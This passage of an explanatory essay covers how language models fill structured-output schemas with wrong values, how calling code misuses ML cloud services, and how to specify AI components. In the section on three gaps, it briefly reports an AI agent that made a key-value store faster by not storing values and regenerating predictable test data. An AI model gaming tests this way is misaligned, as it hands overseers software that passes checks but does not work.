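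The main measure is the percentage of fields whose value exactly matches the expected one. A reply that breaks the schema scores zero for all its fields, so the measure counts both invalid replies and wrong values as errors. The last column divides this percentage by the share of valid replies, which gives a rough figure for the valid ones alone.

| Source | Best model | Schema-valid replies | Fields exactly right | Fields right in valid replies |
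|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | about 85% |
| Scanned documents | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | about 68% |
| Meeting transcripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | about 28% |

The share of fully correct replies is lower than the share of correct fields, because one wrong field makes the whole reply wrong. On the text questions, 99.97% of GPT-5.4's replies matched the schema, but only 48.6% had every field right. On the meeting transcripts, no model got more than about one reply in 115 entirely right.

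Some of these errors come from the scoring method. If the expected nationality is "American", the answer "United States" scores zero, though many programs could use either. Correct items in an unexpected order also score zero. A softer measure that gives credit for shared words raises GLM-4.7's score to 88.4% on text and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 46.4% on meetings. The large increase on meetings makes 23.7% a poor estimate of how often a model understands what people said. Even with the softer measure, many of the remaining errors could be real. In one meeting the target market was "15 to 35 years", and a model returned "25 to 35".

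Singh and colleagues also turned reasoning off wherever they could, and used the lowest reasoning setting for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini. They argue that extraction is mostly finding and copying, and that developers often run extraction programs without reasoning. That seems reasonable for finding a name in a short passage, but less convincing for a long meeting in which several people change their minds, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

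In the main test, the schema was only in the prompt. When Singh and colleagues enforced it with three models on the meeting transcripts, field accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 27.0% with enforcement, above the paper's reported best of 23.7%. Unexpectedly, GPT-5.4 matched the schema less often with enforcement (80.8%) than without it (86.9%). Some replies may have been cut off at the 2,048-token limit, which is one of the few ways output can break a schema under constrained decoding.

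JigsawStack, the company that made the benchmark, ranks its own model, Interfaze-Beta, sixth overall among its competitors. This conflict of interest is a reason for caution about the ranking, but it matters much less for the finding that all 21 models were better at matching schemas than at filling them in correctly.

### LLMStructBench: does enforcement produce more wrong values?

Tenckhoff and colleagues used 995 emails, such as IT support tickets and sick-leave requests, to test 22 open models, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o for reference. The open models came from the Qwen3, Phi, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 families. The researchers tried five ways of asking for JSON. The most informative comparison is between putting the schema and an example in the prompt, and doing the same while also enforcing the schema through the API:

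| Total across models | Prompt only | Prompt and enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct replies | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Missing values or fields | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Failed replies | 1,597 | 18 |

Schema enforcement nearly eliminated failures but came with 46% more wrong values and extra fields. Part of the increase probably comes from how errors are counted. A reply that fails completely has no fields to get wrong, so forcing it into the right form can turn one failure into several wrong values. The increase matters even if the model understood the email equally well with and without enforcement, because wrong values don't trigger an error.

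The way failures are counted cannot explain all of the results. The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 almost never failed outright in either condition, but the number of its entirely correct replies fell from 433 to 364 when Tenckhoff and colleagues added enforcement. For GPT-4o, the number of replies with at least one error rose from 473 to 555. Distortion from masking might be responsible, or having to begin with a brace might have led to less careful answers, but the experiment does not separate these explanations.

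The scoring is again very strict for some fields. The support-ticket schema has a field for a "detailed description" of the problem. A model can describe a broken login accurately in many ways, but its description counts as a mistake unless it very closely matches the reference text. GPT-4o and the largest Gemma model both scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that gives partial credit, but produced entirely correct replies for only about 52% of the emails.

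Another condition enforced the schema without mentioning the structure in the prompt. It produced 28,903 wrong values or extra fields, compared with 20,652 when the prompt also contained the schema and an example. Developers who enforce a schema should therefore still describe the expected structure in the prompt.

### How large is the gap in late 2026?

The three benchmarks do not establish how often current models produce schema-valid outputs that are wrong. None of them included GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic now use in their own examples, and many of the models tested are small or old. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. The results don't justify concluding that a current model gets 17% of text fields wrong, and there is even less reason to apply the 23.7% figure for meetings to every recording.

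Studies from November 2026 still find schema-valid replies with the wrong content. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) compared six Python implementations of workflows that validate replies against a schema. Automated scoring flagged problems in replies that had passed validation, especially in information extraction and compliance questions, and far less often in summaries. Human reviewers would have to confirm the flags before they could be used as error rates, and automated scoring may miss more problems in summaries than in other tasks.

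*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) looked at tool calls, where a mistake can make a program act on the wrong thing. It used part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model calls the expected function with the expected arguments. The Llama and Mistral models it tested already produced the right format every time, and enforcing a schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.

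## How can the calling code misuse a good output?

Most of the wrong values in those benchmarks came from the model. A program can also go wrong when the model does its task well, because the surrounding code requests the wrong task or misinterprets the output. Researchers first documented this in programs that call narrower machine-learning services, such as photo labeling or speech transcription.

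### A study of 360 applications

*Are Machine Learning Cloud APIs Used Correctly?* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examined 360 open-source applications that used Google's or Amazon's services, 120 each for vision, speech and language. It found at least one misuse in about 69% of the applications.

Developers had reported very few bugs of this kind, so the researchers had to find them themselves. They read the manuals, measured how the services behaved and inspected every call in every application. When a call looked wrong, they designed an alternative and tested whether the original gave worse results, took longer or cost more. They also reported representative cases to the developers, who confirmed many of them.

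Many of the misuses behind the 69% only wasted time or money rather than producing wrong answers. For example, 106 applications sent photos at a higher resolution than the model could benefit from. The most common misuse, in 206 applications, was sending input without making sure the service would accept it. None of those 206 handled the resulting errors, so they could crash, but a crash is easy to notice. The misuses that mainly produce wrong results without an error were choosing the wrong service (15 applications) and misreading a sentiment score (24). Together, these two affected at most 39 of the 360 applications, or 11%.

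Wan and colleagues trace the mistakes to features of machine learning itself, including overlap between tasks. Google offers two services that read text in images, one for short text and one for long documents. On handwritten paragraphs, the short-text service had an error rate of about 18%, while the other made almost no mistakes. The documentation did not clearly explain this difference, and six of the 52 applications that used either service called the wrong one.

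Input requirements cause trouble too. Amazon's face-comparison service requires images smaller than 5 MB, so an application that opens a door for recognised faces could stop working if someone installed a higher-resolution camera. Finally, outputs can look simpler than they are, because a service may reduce a complicated calculation to a label or a couple of numbers that the code needs to interpret correctly.

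Under Meyer's rules for contracts, these are mostly bugs in the caller, which either broke a precondition or relied on something the service didn't guarantee. But developers can follow a contract only if it is documented, and the documentation for the two text services left out the relevant terms.

### The fridge app

Whats-In-Your-Fridge takes a photo inside a fridge, uses a vision service to identify the food, and suggests recipes. Its code calls image classification, which describes the photo as a whole. It should call object detection, which labels each object in the photo.

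Suppose the fridge contains milk, eggs and spinach. Classification might return "refrigerator", which describes the photo correctly but doesn't help in choosing a recipe. Object detection could return the three ingredients. A more accurate classifier would not fix the app, because it might only return "refrigerator" more reliably.

Five of the 57 applications that used either service chose the wrong one. Phoenix, another application that made this mistake, is supposed to detect fire in photos and warn users. Because it uses classification, it is likely to miss flames that fill only a small part of the photo. Its developers confirmed the bug.

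Wan and colleagues call these accuracy bugs. They look like the errors of an inaccurate model, so developers can easily blame the model and overlook a simple mistake in the calling code. Traditional tests rarely expose them, and some of the same researchers later built Keeper, a tool for testing programs that use these services.

### The journal app

JournalBot uses Google's sentiment service to judge the mood of a user's journal. The service returns a score for the emotion, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and a magnitude, which starts at 0, has no upper limit and indicates how strong the emotion is. According to Google's documentation, developers should use both and treat the text as neutral if either is close to zero.

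JournalBot uses only the score, and treats anything below zero as unhappiness. Suppose a user writes "Took the bus to work, had soup for lunch", and the service returns a score of −0.05 and a magnitude of 0.1. That is a sensible result for a text with almost no emotion, but JournalBot tells the user that they might be going through a bad time.

Ben Amor, Abdellatif and Ghaleb (2025), in *A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses*, suggest a correction. In simplified form:

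```
# JournalBot
if score < 0:
    mood = "unhappy"

# Corrected
if abs(score) < 0.15 or magnitude < 0.15:
    mood = "neutral"
elif score < 0:
    mood = "unhappy"
else:
    mood = "happy"
```

A schema could not have caught the original mistake, because both numbers have the right type and are in the right range, and the missing rule is about what they mean.

Wan and colleagues found that 24 of the 62 applications that used this service misread its output. They then wrote a static checker, a program that analyses code without running it, to look for applications that never use both numbers. It flagged 360 of 975 applications (37%). They examined 30 of the flagged applications by hand and found one false alarm.

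Using both numbers is only a proxy for interpreting them correctly, though. A program that reacts only to scores below −0.7 would fail this check, but it would probably be right most of the time. A program that uses both numbers nonsensically would be falsely accepted.

### When a model error does no harm

The calling code can also make a wrong output harmless. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Efficient Customization of Neural Networks for ML Applications*, describe a program that sorts rubbish by sending a photo to a classification service and looking up the returned labels in its own lists. "Paper" and "Glass" are on the recycling list, and "Shirt" and "Jacket" are on the donation list, so the program still chooses donation if the service labels a shirt as a jacket.

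If the photo shows a shirt and the model returns "Jacket", the label is wrong but the program still correctly recommends donation. If the model returns "Paper", the program wrongly recommends recycling. The program stops at the first match, so the order of the labels also matters. "Shirt, Paper" leads to donation and "Paper, Shirt" to recycling.

Liu and colleagues call the code that maps a model's output to a branch of the program its decision process. Let M(x) be the model's output for an input x, T(x) the correct output according to a human, and App the decision process. The model makes an error whenever M(x) ≠ T(x). The error is critical only if it changes the program's decision:

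App(M(x)) ≠ App(T(x))

Researchers studied 77 applications to find out how much room the calling code leaves for harmless errors. Some popular image models recognise more than 10,000 labels, but no application used more than 54 of them to make decisions. Applications also grouped labels, with an average of 4.7 leading to the same branch. The labels that mattered varied widely between applications, and 88% of pairs had none in common.

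A wrongly added label can also be critical or harmless depending on which label it is. Aander-ETL, a photo album program, checks all the returned labels for a landmark first, then for a building and then for a person. If the model wrongly adds "Landmark" to a photo of a person, the program files it under landmarks and never reaches the check for people. Wrongly adding "Person" to a photo of a landmark has no effect, because the program has already filed the photo under landmarks.

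### Retraining the model to suit the program

Liu and colleagues built a system called ChameleonAPI that uses this idea to give each application its own version of a model. The application's code stays the same. The system works in three steps:

1. A parser works out which labels lead to which branch. It analyses the code with an unknown value in place of the model's output, and a solver finds the labels that would send the program down each path.
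2. The system builds a loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. An ordinary loss function would penalise "Jacket" for a photo of a shirt. This one adds a penalty when no label from the correct group scores high enough for the program to notice it, or when a label from a wrong group would make the program choose the wrong branch.
3. The system retrains an existing model with this loss function, on examples chosen for the application.

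For a group of 21 applications, retraining took between 8 and 24 minutes each on a single graphics card. Liu and colleagues estimate that it would cost less than a dollar per application. They tested the results on 57 applications:

| Model | Average share of wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Open model without retraining | 31% |
| Best answer from Google, Amazon or Microsoft for each input | 28% |
| Open model retrained with an ordinary loss function | 22% |
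| ChameleonAPI | 16% |

ChameleonAPI made about half as many wrong decisions as the original model, and 43% fewer than the best commercial answers. Much of the gain came from ordinary retraining on examples chosen for each application, which lowered the rate of wrong decisions by nine percentage points. The new loss function lowered it by another six.

In one application, a model trained with this loss function missed 21% of the correct labels, compared with 18% under an ordinary loss function, but led to 44% fewer wrong decisions. The model would be a poor choice for another program that used the labels differently. A developer who changed the original program's lists might also have to retrain it.

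The tests used roughly equal numbers of inputs for each branch, but real users' inputs would not be so evenly split. When Liu and colleagues varied the mix for Aander-ETL, the advantage generally grew with more photos of people and shrank with more photos of landmarks. They also had no access to the commercial models, so they retrained open ones with similar accuracy.

A more basic limitation is that ChameleonAPI assumes the program makes the correct decision whenever it receives a correct output. If the sentiment service returns an accurate −0.05 and JournalBot treats the user as unhappy, ChameleonAPI counts that as a success. Retraining a model this way can reduce the harm from the model's errors, but it doesn't fix bugs in the calling code.

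### The 2025 catalogue and MLmisFinder

Ben Amor and colleagues extended the list of misuses to 20, using research papers, the cloud providers' documentation and 87 open-source projects, in which they found 290 occurrences. Their list also covers services for training and deploying models, so many entries, such as failing to save progress during training, have little to do with interpreting outputs. They kept only four of the misuses from the 2021 study, partly because some of the others could occur with any cloud service. The mistakes in the fridge and journal apps are both on their list.

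They also surveyed 50 practitioners, 80% of whom agreed that misinterpreting outputs was a misuse. Among those who agreed, 82% had encountered it in at least some of their projects. When asked why misuses happen, 58% of respondents chose not understanding what the services can do, and half chose a lack of documentation. Only 12% of those invited completed the survey, and they may have been unusually interested in the problem.

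*MLmisFinder* (Ben Amor, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for seven of the 20 misuses. In a test against 107 projects that people had examined by hand, 96.7% of the detector's warnings were right overall (precision), and it found 97% of the real misuses (recall).

The detector is worse at finding misread outputs than these averages suggest. All of its warnings about that misuse were right, but it missed almost a quarter of the real cases. Two very common misuses raise the overall figures a lot: not monitoring for changes in the incoming data, and not checking that training and test data have the same structure. The detector flagged these in 98% and 97% of 817 projects, respectively. If nearly every project really has these problems, a detector that flagged every project would score almost as well. The unweighted average precision for the seven misuses is about 93%.

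Only 17.3% of the 2021 checker's warnings about misread outputs were right on the newer projects, compared with 29 of the 30 that Wan and colleagues had examined. The projects were different, but the two teams may also have disagreed about what counts as misreading an output.

MLmisFinder found misread outputs in only 1.5% of the 817 projects, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 39% in the 2021 study. MLmisFinder's projects used all kinds of machine-learning services, whereas Wan and colleagues counted only applications that used the sentiment service. The practitioners' 82% is different again because each of them was recalling several projects.

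### Which misuses carry over to language models?

Problems with inputs and limits carry over most directly. In *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied 100 open-source applications that combined a language model with a searchable store of documents. Of these, 83 failed to check the format of the model's input. One of them, PDF-ChatBot, treated scanned documents as if they were empty. In 85 applications, the prompt could exceed the amount of text the model accepted. Newer models accept much more text, so that figure is probably too high for applications written today. Limits on the number of requests still apply, and the MLmisFinder paper's example of mishandling them is a program that calls an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud.

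Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, looked for nine poor practices, or "code smells", in code that calls language models. They found at least one in 73.5% of 692 open-source systems. A code smell is not necessarily a bug, so this is not a failure rate. Some of the nine would have been familiar in 2021, such as sending unnecessarily large images. Others are specific to language models, such as leaving out the system message (the general instructions for the model) or not saying how much reasoning the model should do. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues also recommend setting the temperature explicitly. They acknowledge that this advice may become obsolete for some models, but it is already poor advice for models that reject the setting.

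Most of the catalogue's entries on training don't apply to a developer who only calls a finished model, though they could matter to one who trains a customised version.

The fridge app's mistake takes a different form with a general-purpose model, which can do both image classification and object detection. The developer chooses between them in the prompt. "What is in this photo?" might produce "the inside of a fridge", but the app needs "List every food item in this photo". Shao and colleagues give a similar example with the question "how about Ottawa?", which calls for descriptions of scenery in a travel app and statistics in a data-analysis app. A static checker can easily identify which function a program calls, but determining whether a prompt describes the right task is much harder.

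The journal app's mistake is easier to avoid, because the developer can define a schema with "positive", "neutral" and "negative" instead of interpreting two numbers. But a developer who asks the model for a confidence between 0 and 1 has to interpret a number again, usually without even the kind of guidance Google gives for a score of −0.05. This makes the problem worse, since the model wrote a confidence of 0.8 because the schema required a number. Code can also ignore part of a reply or decision, as skyvern's did with the denied click.

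Any program that uses a model's reply to choose a branch can have harmless errors too. If the help-desk program sent "technical" and "other" emails to the same team, confusing those two labels would not affect where an email went. Developers usually can't retrain a commercial language model with their own loss function, but they may not need to. The rubbish-sorting program could use a schema that lists "recycle", "compost" and "donate", so that the model chooses the destination directly. But the sorting rules would then no longer be in code that a developer can read and test. If the local recycling centre stopped accepting glass, the developer would have to explain this in the prompt and hope that the model applied the new rule, instead of deleting one word from a list.

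## What states the intended behaviour of an AI component?

A prompt for sorting rubbish is easier to write than the lists of labels it replaces, but someone has to interpret it.

An IEEE glossary from 1990 defines a specification as a document that sets out requirements, design or behaviour "in a complete, precise, verifiable manner". *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can describe a trained component's behaviour this way, because the behaviour comes from data rather than from a developer's definition. Developers can only give partial statements of what they want. The table gives examples for an invoice reader, a component that reads a supplier's invoice and returns the amount to pay.

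| Candidate | Example | Can it decide whether one output is right? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Return the amount due" | Only if someone interprets it |
| Labelled examples | 500 old invoices with their correct amounts | Yes, but only for those 500 |
| Accuracy target | At least 99% of amounts are correct | No |
| List of rules | The amount is positive and no larger than the printed total | It can show that some outputs are wrong, but rarely that one is right |
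| Reference procedure | A stronger model reads the same invoice | It can decide only whether the output matches the reference |
| A person's judgement | An accountant reads the invoice | Usually |

### Stating a task and checking its result

*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to verify a result. In ordinary software, a requirements document is a statement specification, and a set of tests can serve as the solution specification.

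Sometimes one sentence both states a task and provides a way to check answers. For example, anyone can check an answer to "Solve x³ − x = 0" by substituting it into the equation. Substituting x = 1 gives 1 − 1 = 0, so 1 is a solution, while x = 2 gives 8 − 2 = 6, so 2 is not. But substitution does not show that an answer is complete. The answer "x = 0" passes the check but leaves out the other two solutions, 1 and −1.

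A question can be clear without giving the user a way to check the answer. Someone who asks "What is the longest river in the world?" may not know that "the Mississippi" is wrong. "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" is unclear, because the user might want the flight time from Italy to France or the driving time from Venice, California to Paris, Texas. Adding the missing details would fix the question, but the user still couldn't check the answer. Stoica and colleagues consider some tasks inherently ambiguous, such as writing a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style. The user may not know what a good one looks like before reading it.

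A prompt is mainly a statement specification, which describes the task, so improving it does not give the program a way to check replies. "Return the amount due" may be clear to an accountant, but the code that receives "900" cannot use that sentence to check the number. A schema provides a check, but Stoica and colleagues call it a weak solution specification because it mostly covers syntax.

### What prompts leave out

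Developers expect a model to fill in some details, as a colleague would. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well models do this. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and wrote prompts that stated some and omitted others. Scripts and a second model checked the outputs, and the second model agreed with human judgements 95.6% of the time.

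In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. Developers are also likely to overlook these situational requirements when they try out a few typical inputs.

A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may stop meeting it after an update. Across model updates, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements that prompts left unstated, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce output that was easy to skim.

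Putting every requirement in the prompt creates a different problem, because models miss a larger share of requirements when given many at once. Models met 98.7% of requirements when each was stated alone. When the prompt stated 19 together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. If GPT-4o's failures were independent, fewer than one output in 20 would meet all 19 requirements. Newer models can probably follow longer lists.

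Yang and colleagues got better results by using a program to search for the best subset of requirements to include in the prompt. The program often removed requirements that models already met without being told, and it shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The prompt that works best may therefore leave out some of what the developer wants. The removed requirements still matter, especially when the model changes, so developers need to record and test them outside the prompt.

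Prompts are also hard to read as specifications because of what they combine. *The Prompt Triangle* (2026) describes them as hybrids that mix requirements with decisions about the solution. A later developer may not be able to tell whether "read the last page first" is something the company wants or a trick that helped an older model. Some requirements enter the prompt only after something goes wrong. According to *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026), developers often have to correct unintended output by adding knowledge they had never put into words.

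### Labelled examples and accuracy targets

A labelled example can settle a question that the prompt leaves open. Suppose an invoice shows a total of £1,200 and a deposit of £300 that the company has already paid. The label "900" shows that the component should subtract the deposit.

Labelled examples specify behaviour only for the inputs they contain. An invoice reader that memorised 500 labelled invoices and returned zero for every other invoice would match all the examples. The labels may also be wrong or disputed, since people usually write them by hand. For some tasks it is hard to establish the right label, and Jöckel and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a cancer therapy was successful.

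An accuracy target states how often a component must be right. Jöckel and colleagues give the example of a German road sign recognition system that must detect stop signs correctly with a probability of 91%. A developer can also ask for a level of confidence in the test result, such as 99.9% confidence that the true accuracy is at least 95%.

Such a target applies to a population of outputs, so no single output can violate it on its own. An invoice reader with a 99% target meets it by getting 992 of 1,000 invoices right. Checking against the labels identifies the eight wrong answers, but the target allows any particular answer to be wrong as long as enough of the others are right. The target can still be unambiguous. Stoica and colleagues point out that an unambiguous specification can describe a random system, such as a queue with known average arrival and service rates.

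An accuracy target also depends on what counts as a right answer and which inputs are measured. An invoice-reading system could reach 99% by getting every British invoice right and every foreign one wrong, if 1% of invoices came from abroad. The target would count a £5 mistake the same as a £50,000 one. Stoica and colleagues suggest measuring a system's performance at launch and using that figure as the specification of its overall behaviour, but they warn that performance can change when users start sending different requests.

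Jöckel and colleagues write that trained models have no equivalent of a fault that developers can locate and fix, so teams normally revise a model only when its overall performance is too low. Rewording a prompt may correct the output for one invoice but cause errors in others.

### Rules

Rules can show that a single output is wrong. Stoica and colleagues describe a Chevrolet customer-service chatbot that agreed to sell a late-model car for $1. They suggest specifying what makes an offer valid, including a minimum price, and monitoring the offers. Code can check every offer against the minimum price, which would have caught the $1 offer.

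But most lists of rules are incomplete, like the one-line postcondition for findMax. The chatbot could still offer the wrong car at a permitted price. An invoice reader that returned £1,200 in the deposit example would satisfy both rules in the table, since the amount is positive and no larger than the printed total.

Some rules also need interpretation. "Give only safe health advice" belongs on a health chatbot's list, but a program can't apply it without a definition of "safe". Adding more rules also makes the list harder to maintain. Earlier AI researchers tried to write down experts' judgement as rules in expert systems. The rules grew inconsistent, interacted unpredictably and became expensive to maintain, as Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) recall in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*.

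### A reference procedure

A developer can also define the right answer as whatever a particular procedure would return. *Semantic Operators* (2024) does this for database operations that take English instructions, such as "keep the emails that report a login problem". The paper's system, LOTUS, defines each operation by a "gold algorithm" that specifies how to call the model. For a filter, it runs a strong model on each row separately and keeps the rows for which the model returns yes. For a join, which matches rows from two tables, it runs the model on every pair, so matching 1,000 invoices with 1,000 purchase orders would take a million calls.

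Because the gold algorithm is often too expensive to run on everything, LOTUS approximates it. Its faster filter works roughly like this:

1. A cheap model gives every row a score for how likely it is to match, and the strong model labels a sample of the rows.
2. LOTUS uses the sample to choose an upper and a lower threshold for the scores.
3. It keeps the rows above the upper threshold, drops those below the lower one, and asks the strong model about the rest.

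The user sets targets for precision and recall, and a failure probability, δ. Precision is the share of rows kept by the faster filter that the gold algorithm would also keep, and recall is the share of the gold algorithm's rows that the faster filter finds. With both targets at 90% and δ = 0.2, the default in the paper's tests, the filter should meet both targets in at least 80% of runs.

Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, write the accuracy of such a system on n records as

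accuracy = (number of records with ŷᵢ = O(xᵢ)) / n

where ŷᵢ is the system's answer for record xᵢ and O(xᵢ) is the expensive model's answer. They call the expensive model the oracle, but nothing in the formula requires its answers to be right. Suppose the oracle classifies 900 of 1,000 emails correctly in a yes-or-no task, and a cheaper system agrees with it on 900. If the 100 disagreements are all on emails that the oracle got right, the cheaper system gets only 800 right. If they are all on emails that the oracle got wrong, it gets all 1,000 right. The same 90% guarantee is compatible with both.

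The statistical guarantee can fail too. LOTUS chooses its thresholds with a normal approximation, which becomes reliable only as the sample grows. LOTUS met its targets in its developers' repeated trials, but Zeighami and colleagues found cases in which SUPG, an earlier method that relies on the same kind of approximation, missed its target more than 75% of the time when the user had allowed a 10% failure rate. Their method, BARGAIN, gives a guarantee that also holds for small samples.

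The choice of reference is partly arbitrary. The strong model may be the best one available to the user, so a new release can change the definition of a correct result even if the instruction stays the same. *Sema* (2026), a more recent system, also gives each operation a reference algorithm, but not always the one LOTUS uses. To rank rows, Sema sorts them all by selection sort, while LOTUS finds the top few with quick-select. Both use a model to compare pairs of rows. If the model ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, the two algorithms can put different rows first, and each result is correct by its own system's definition.

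A reference procedure is still very useful for making a program cheaper without changing its behaviour much, but the developer can't use it to judge whether the original behaviour was good.

### A person's judgement

People can often judge a particular result more easily than they can state the general rule behind it. An accountant may see at once that the AI component should have subtracted the deposit, even if nobody had thought to mention deposits. A person's judgement is therefore the most direct way to compare an output with the developer's intent.

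A reviewer's judgement of one output doesn't settle the next case, and two accountants may disagree about the same one. Reviewers sometimes lack the information they need, as when a user who asks which river is longest doesn't know the answer. People's views can also change as they see what a system does. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, a company doesn't realise that it wants a human to approve large refunds until an AI agent has processed its first four-figure one. If the company had asked its managers beforehand to describe acceptable refunds, they might have answered honestly without mentioning human approval.

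### Three gaps between intent and the real world

Krentsel and colleagues set out the chain that connects what people want with how software behaves in use. They write mainly about code produced by AI agents, but the same chain works for an invoice reader:

- **Intent:** the company wants to pay its suppliers what it owes them.
- **Stated requirements:** "Return the invoice total as a number."
- **Assumed environment:** suppliers send typed invoices of one or two pages, with numbers in the British format.
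- **Real world:** the invoices that suppliers actually send.
- **Evaluator:** a test on 200 invoices with known totals.

The requirement gap is the difference between the stated requirements and the intent. In the deposit example, the reader returns the invoice total of £1,200, which meets the requirements, but the company overpays by £300.

The model gap is the difference between the assumed environment and the real one. "Model" here means a set of assumptions about the environment, not an AI model. For example, a German supplier writes "1.250" for one thousand two hundred and fifty euros. The invoice reader returns 1.25, and no test catches the mistake because the developer assumed every invoice would use British formatting.

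The evaluation gap arises when the evaluator accepts a component that violates the stated requirements within the assumed environment. For example, a developer expects some invoices to have two pages, but all 200 test invoices have one. The invoice reader passes the test, but returns the subtotal from the bottom of page one whenever there is a second page.

Each gap needs a different repair. For the deposit, the requirement should become "return the amount still due", and the tests should change to match. More tests of the old requirement would only confirm £1,200 as correct. For the German invoice, the developer could add foreign formats to the assumed environment and the tests, or have the program send invoices in unfamiliar formats to a person. For the two-page invoice, the requirements and assumptions were fine, so the developer has to fix the reader and add longer invoices to the tests.

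One failure can involve more than one gap. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent that was supposed to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them on request. The agent made it about six times faster by not storing the values. The test values were predictable, so the new code could regenerate them. There was a requirement gap because nobody had written down that the database must keep whatever its users give it. There was also a model gap because real users' values, unlike the test values, would not be predictable.

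A formal proof can close the evaluation gap for ordinary code with fixed requirements and a fixed assumed environment, but no such proof exists for a model call. If the requirement is an accuracy target, such as 99% correct invoice totals, one misread two-page invoice doesn't violate it. The evaluation gap then exists only if the invoice reader passes its test while its true accuracy on the expected invoices is below 99%.

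Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that the requirement and model gaps are closed in an open, changing world. For the requirement gap, someone would have to know how the responsible people would judge every relevant case, including cases they have never considered. For the model gap, someone would have to show that the assumptions omit nothing important. Adding detail only produces a larger set of assumptions, which may omit something else.

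They allow exceptions for narrow tasks. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers x and y has only 65,536 possible input pairs, and the right answer is always (x + y) mod 256. Both gaps can be closed if this sum is all that anyone cares about, but they reopen if someone also cares about the circuit's speed or how it behaves when hot.

A developer usually can't prove that the gaps are closed, but the remaining gaps may be too small to matter, for example if an invoice reader handles invoices from three suppliers who never change their templates.

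### Clearer specifications or fitness for purpose?

Stoica and colleagues think clearer specifications are the way to turn AI development into proper engineering. If nobody knows what each component should do, it is hard to say what the whole system should do or to replace a component safely. They think most prompts are ambiguous because clear ones are hard to write, but that much of this ambiguity is avoidable. For example, a tool could ask a model for several versions of a program that counts the word "The" in a file. If some versions ignored capitalisation and others didn't, the tool could ask the user which they wanted.

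*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) provides some experimental support. In the study, 72 people each used the free version of ChatGPT with GPT-4o for one of two small Python tasks, such as suggesting free meeting times. One group could start prompting immediately. Another first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs and constraints. A third filled in a longer template that also covered edge cases, forbidden behaviours, tie-breaking rules and conditions that must always hold.

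| Preparation | Average failures in 33 hidden tests |
|---|---|
| None | 21.5 |
| Short template | 19.7 |
| Long template | 11.4 |

The long template also made people more cautious. Those who wrote no specification overestimated their code's pass rate by about 23 percentage points, while those who used the long template underestimated theirs by about 22.

The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. In a statistical model that controlled for the task, the long template still roughly halved the expected number of failures, but this was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The hidden tests also included plausible rules that the task descriptions didn't state, and the test categories closely matched headings in the long template, so the template may have directed people towards what the researchers planned to test. A good template is supposed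 to do something like this, but developers of other software may not have one that fits so well. Even with the long template, the code failed about a third of the tests on average, and only one of the 72 participants passed them all.

Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, develops fitness for purpose, the alternative that Kang and Shaw recommended. She thinks software engineers should seek enough confidence that software works well enough for what people need in the setting where they use it. Complete specifications are often impractical or impossible because much of what matters is tacit, and people may not mention it or even know that they know it. She recalls a chemical plant that moved its operators into a central control room, where they could no longer notice the odd smells and sounds that had warned them of problems. An AI model has a similar disadvantage because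 it can access only knowledge that has left some digital trace.

Shaw also retells an older example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. The requirement for a computer that controlled a chemical reactor was "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were". The engineers meant the temperature and pressure. The programmers thought it meant the computer's own settings, including the position of a valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve to add more catalyst, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated.

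Both sides could cite this example. A clearer sentence would have prevented the accident, as Stoica and colleagues would expect. But both groups presumably thought the sentence was already clear, so telling them to write more clearly might not have helped. Someone had to notice that the two groups understood it differently.

The positions are closer than they first appear. Stoica and colleagues accept that most everyday software gets by with weak specifications because its failures do little harm. Shaw wants developers to demand more confidence as failures become more serious and as people become less likely to notice them in time. Stoica and Zaharia also co-wrote *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, which accepts that there is generally no way to certify that written requirements are complete, and recommends continually revising them in response to what happens in use.

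The remaining disagreement is mostly about what developers should aim for. Clearer specifications are worthwhile when the developer could easily have stated the missing requirement, such as how to treat deposits. But the company still has to decide how many wrong payments to tolerate, and a model may not follow even a clear specification. Fitness for purpose therefore seems the better overall standard for an AI component, though a team can call almost anything "good enough" after the fact. Shaw's answer is for developers to choose, for each project, which properties are important and how much confidence they need in each, which requires writing at least a partial specification.

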